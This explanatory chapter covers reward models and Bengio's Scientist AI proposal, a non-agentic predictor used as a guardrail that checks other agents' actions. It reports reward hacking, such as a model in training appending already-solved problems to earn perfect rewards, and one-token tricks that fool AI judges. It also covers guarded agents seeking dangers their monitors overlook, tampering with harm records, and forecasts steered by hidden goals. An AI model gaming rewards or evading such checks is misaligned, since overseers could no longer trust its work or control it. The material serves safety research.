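Developers often train a language model with a reward model, which learns from pairs of responses in which someone has marked the better one. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) compares discriminative reward models, which score each response, with generative ones, which read both responses and write "A" or "B". The paper's own model, also called GRAM, is generative and first learns to write pairs of responses. The table shows how often each model picked the better response.

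| Test data | Discriminative | Generative | GRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar (same source as training) | 69.3% | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| New (RewardBench) | 74.1% | 80.0% | 85.1% |
| New (HHH-Alignment) | 76.0% | 80.3% | 85.4% |

The discriminative model did better than the ordinary generative one on familiar data and worse on new data. But a "generative" model here usually just writes out a verdict, without modeling how the response arose. The verdict comes last, as the label did in the version of the toxic-comment experiment that relied on shortcuts. GRAM's first stage does model responses, but it doesn't model the person whose preferences GRAM has to predict.

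Reward models of this kind have weaknesses too. *RM-Distiller* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists a smaller version of GRAM as correct on only 40.0% of the hard comparisons in another test, where guessing would give 50%.

Models in training also learn to exploit flaws in reward models. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on math problems, using a generative reward model to check its solutions. The language model learned to append unrelated problems it had already solved, earning perfect rewards while its test accuracy fell to nearly zero. The researchers stopped this by restricting the format of its answers. According to *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), even an opening such as "Solution" can earn an undeserved reward from many strong models. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) aims to predict, before training begins, which of these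 flaws a model will exploit.

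## A proposal to build a system that explains but does not pursue goals

Inverse reinforcement learning and reward models are attempts to give a system the right goal. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, wants to build a powerful system that has no goals of its own. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) call it *Scientist AI*. It would explain what it observes and estimate how probable events are. People would use its estimates for research or to check what other AI systems propose to do. In June 2025, Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to develop it.

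### Theories and answers

Scientist AI is a design for a latent-cause model whose hidden causes include theories of how something works. One of its two parts is a world model, which is meant to cover far more than a game agent's world model does. It generates theories that could explain the data, writes them as statements about causes and effects, and uses Bayes' rule to give each one a posterior probability.

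The prior favors short theories. Each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its prior probability, so a theory 10 bits longer than another starts out 1,024 times less probable and has to fit the data much better to become equally probable.

The *inference machine* answers questions by averaging over the theories:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(theory | data) · P(answer | question, theory)

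No computer could go through every theory, so a neural network learns to approximate the sum. It can practice on imaginary cases that the world model generates. Bengio and colleagues compare this to the game of Go, whose rules fit on a page, although playing well takes a large network. A program that knows the rules can generate as many practice games as it needs. But the rules of Go are known in advance, and they acknowledge that such systems have generally been less successful when they had to learn the world model themselves.

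### Why its designers expect it to be safer

The CoinRun agent could acquire the wrong goal because its training reinforced whatever actions led to reward. Scientist AI would output only probabilities, keep no memory between questions and learn from a fixed set of data. Its training would not reward or penalize it for what happened after it gave an answer. If this works, the system would have no goal that could misgeneralize, although its predictions could still be wrong in new conditions.

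The system would also average over theories, which preserves the disagreement between rival explanations, such as the two explanations of the CoinRun reward. Ordinary training can leave a network with any one of the explanations that fit the data.

Finally, Scientist AI would treat what people say as evidence to be explained. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a product has a 70% chance of being safe. Its manufacturer would call it safe 99% of the time if it were safe and 90% if it were not. The manufacturer's statement would raise the probability only to 0.693 / (0.693 + 0.27), or about 72%. If an independent laboratory would call the product safe 95% of the time if it were safe and 10% if it were not, the laboratory's statement alone would raise the probability to about 96%.

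LawZero's main technical paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), builds this into the data. A step called *contextualization* records most text as something a source said at a certain time. For instance, the data would record that the Flat Earth Society made a claim about gravity, and the system would have to estimate whether the claim is true. A language model that infers a hostile author may go on to write as that author would, whereas Scientist AI would infer the author's motives only to help explain the text.

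In most fields, however, the data would contain many claims and few verified facts. Bengio and colleagues assume the system will still learn what "true" means, because one fact can explain why many sources agree. They say this assumption needs to be tested in experiments. A widely shared mistake could also explain the agreement, so a system might learn to report what people believe, like the human simulator in ARC's eliciting latent knowledge problem.

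### Checking another agent's actions

Suppose an AI agent that maintains a hospital's computers proposes to install a software patch. Scientist AI would act as a *guardrail*, a check on the agent's actions before they take effect:

1. It considers the plausible interpretations of the hospital's safety rules, such as whether "do not disrupt care" forbids a short delay in loading records.
2. It estimates the probability that the patch would violate at least one of them.
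3. If that probability is above a threshold, it blocks the patch.

In this example, the world model has three theories about the patch, and the numbers are again invented. The last column shows each theory's posterior divided by the sum of the posteriors of that theory and all more probable ones.

| Theory | Posterior | Chance of harm | Share of running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patch works as described | 0.90 | 0.001 | 1 |
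| It conflicts with some older devices | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.08 / 0.98 ≈ 0.082 |
| It silences patient alarms | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.02 / 1.00 = 0.02 |

The average chance of harm is

0.90 × 0.001 + 0.08 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.9 ≈ 0.023

A system that used only the most probable theory would estimate it at 0.001. Nearly four fifths of the average comes from the theory about alarms, which is probably false.

A more cautious guardrail would use whichever still-plausible theory predicts the most harm. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) analyze such a rule in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* They compare the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. A vote could overrule that member, but the committee's highest estimate of harm can't be lower than that member's.

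Their cautious rule keeps every theory whose share of the running total is at least a cut-off α. With α = 0.05, it drops the theory about alarms and puts the chance of harm at 5%. With α = 0.02 or less, it keeps all three theories and puts the chance at 90%. If the hospital accepted risks of up to 3%, the cautious rule would block the patch at either cut-off, while the average would allow it.

### What the bound guarantees

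Bengio and colleagues proved that the true chance of harm is at most the highest estimate among the theories kept, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, provided that

α < δ × (prior probability of the true theory)

The proof relies on the true theory having produced the data, which means the chance that its posterior ever drops below δ times its prior is at most δ. As long as the posterior stays above that level, the theory's share of the running total is greater than α and the rule keeps the theory. The result covers every step of an agent's activity, even when the data change as the agent acts.

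It assumes that the true theory is on the list with a prior above zero, that the list is countable, and that the posteriors are exact. If observations are independent and come from one unchanging source, a simpler rule also works once there is enough data, though the proof doesn't specify how much. This rule picks the theory with the largest product of posterior and chance of harm, which for the patch is the theory about alarms.

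A stronger guarantee requires a more cautious guardrail. If the three theories about the patch started out equally probable, a 95% guarantee would require α below 0.05 / 3, or about 0.017, and the guardrail would then have to use the estimate of 0.9. At α = 0.05, the guarantee falls to about 85%.

This problem is much worse for realistic theories. If the prior halves with each bit of a theory's length, a 100-bit theory, about as long as a dozen typed characters, has a prior of roughly 10⁻³⁰, and α would have to be even smaller. The guardrail would have to include far-fetched theories in its calculations until the data had made them almost impossible. The 2024 paper lists excessive caution as an open problem.

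Its experiment shows the tradeoff on a small scale. An agent chose among ten slot machines whose payouts depended on a hidden list of ten yes-or-no values, so there were 1,024 possible theories of what the list contained. A payout above a certain level counted as an explosion and ended the game. The researchers ran 10,000 games of up to 25 steps for each guardrail. The cautious rule blocked almost every action when α was near 0. When α was near 1, it blocked few actions, and the agent often caused an explosion. At intermediate values, the rule did about as well as simple averaging. At high values, it usually underestimated the danger of actions with a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

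Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many deaths when its threshold was a 10% risk at each step. If an agent took that risk 25 times, its probability of dying would be 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%. The threshold for a single action therefore has to be far below the total risk developers would accept.

The bound also depends on what "harm" refers to. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when someone records it. As long as the records are correct, both fit the data equally well, as the coin and the wall did in CoinRun. With a low enough α, the rule is very likely to keep both theories. It could then block the first attempt to tamper with the records, if the theory about real harm counts tampering as harmful.

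The third condition, that a goal refer to the intended thing, therefore still applies when the predictor has no goal, but now it applies to the definition of harm. Bengio and colleagues (2026) leave that definition to the designers and say that one able to withstand optimization pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

### Theories that the search misses

The bound offers no protection if the true theory isn't on the list. Without the theory about alarms, the average for the patch would drop from 0.023 to 0.005, and the cautious estimate at a low cut-off would drop from 0.9 to 0.05. The hospital could not tell from these figures that a theory was missing.

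The 2025 proposal compares the search for theories to finding every mountain in the world with only an altimeter. A searcher can use known mountains to guess where others are, but can't be sure of finding them all without visiting every spot. Bengio and colleagues would start the system off with all existing scientific theories, and they expect its approximation to improve with more computing power. Confidence intervals can allow for small errors in a theory the system has found, but they don't help if it has never considered the right theory. This problem, known as model mis-specification, also affects the inference of human values.

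A guarded agent may also look for actions whose dangers the guardrail overlooks, so the dangers it misses won't be random. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that any program that labels every agent safe or unsafe will mislabel at least one. The proof constructs an agent that runs the program on itself and then does the opposite of what the program predicts. But the error can be a false alarm, so a guardrail can still avoid missing dangers if its developers accept that it will block some harmless agents.

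*AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one part of a larger system that also includes independent verification and operational controls. The verification and controls could catch some of what the predictor misses.

### Turning a predictor into an agent

A user could write a program that asks Scientist AI what an agent would do next to reach some goal, carries out the answer, reports the result and asks again. Scientist AI and the program would together form an agent. Bengio and colleagues accept that this could happen, intentionally or by accident. They propose using a second copy of the system to check questions and answers for danger. This helps only if the system's operators keep the second copy in place. Bengio and colleagues say that laws, security measures and treaties are needed too.

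Using Scientist AI for research could also reintroduce agency, because research requires experiments as well as theories. Under the proposal, Scientist AI would suggest the experiments that best distinguish between its theories, and people would carry them out. A search for information can be dangerous even without a harmful goal, as AXIOM's collisions with cars showed, so the guardrail would screen the experiments first.

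### Predictions that come true because people read them

The system's answers can affect the world even if nobody turns it into an agent. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) discusses this problem for an isolated AI that can only answer questions. One of its solutions is to restrict the AI to a limited set of answers that are probably safe.

Suppose a system forecasts whether a bank will collapse. If it announces a 5% chance, customers stay calm and the chance is 5%. If it announces 90%, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance becomes 90%. Both forecasts would be accurate, so accuracy can't determine which one the system should give. A system with a hidden goal could use its choice of forecast to steer events.

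Under the 2025 proposal, the system would give the probability of an event in an imagined world where nobody sees the forecast. That removes the system's freedom to choose its answer, but the answer may be wrong once people see the forecast. If the imagined world contradicts the data, the probability is undefined.

In the 2026 paper, the predictor estimates what would happen after each possible forecast is announced, and a separate program chooses among the forecasts that would prove accurate, using rules that people can inspect. It might pick the forecast that leads to less harm, or give none. The whole system therefore favors some outcomes over others, but it does so through a written rule rather than a preference hidden in a network.

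### Keeping up with the agents it guards

A guardrail that understands less than the agent it checks may not recognize a dangerous plan. The 2025 proposal therefore requires the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent. According to the proposal, a system with a good world model needs less real data and can keep improving by practicing on generated cases. When it was published, researchers had tried the methods for generating theories only in narrow fields, with theories short enough for a network much smaller than the leading language models to handle.

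As a temporary measure, Bengio and colleagues suggest fine-tuning an existing language model to explain and estimate risks. That would reduce the gap in capability, but such a model learned by imitating people, which the full design is meant to avoid. According to the 2026 paper, the full predictor should not start from a pretrained language model, so LawZero can't build it from the most capable ones.

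### What LawZero has shown so far

LawZero's most detailed result is a theorem in the July 2026 paper. It calls a predictor dangerous if its answers, even after the guardrail has checked them, would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount. The theorem states that

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

The paper groups untrained predictors by how far they are from the correct probabilities. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The paper gives no measured values and says neither number can be computed directly in practice.

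Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, harm requires a guardrail for a mental health chatbot to wrongly approve 100 messages to each of 100 users. If each error had a probability of 1% and the errors were independent, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that this is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. Errors in neural networks often have a common cause, such as the "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o. If one flaw caused all 10,000 errors, the probability of all of them occurring could be close to the probability of the flaw.

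They expect C to be small because training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers. But this training method doesn't fully exist yet. For instance, the paper lists requirements for contextualization but gives no finished algorithm. It also excludes misuse, deliberately misleading questions and harm from honest mistakes, and it measures danger by the ideal posterior, which may be wrong about the world.

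The paper suggests testing the claim that R is small by training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar errors. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none would not prove it.

LawZero's research list includes the 2025 proposal, a non-technical overview and one experiment on existing language models. In the experiment, models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could detect when researchers disturbed their internal activity, and could often identify the affected sentence perfectly. The experiment didn't test a Scientist AI. The list also doesn't include a comparison between a Scientist AI and an ordinary language model as guardrails, which would most directly test the proposal's practical value.

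Money and computing power are now less of an obstacle. LawZero started with $40 million from philanthropists, and *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports a further CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components at scale. According to *How to keep AI in check?* (Be Giant, 2026), published in November, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for other companies' AI systems.
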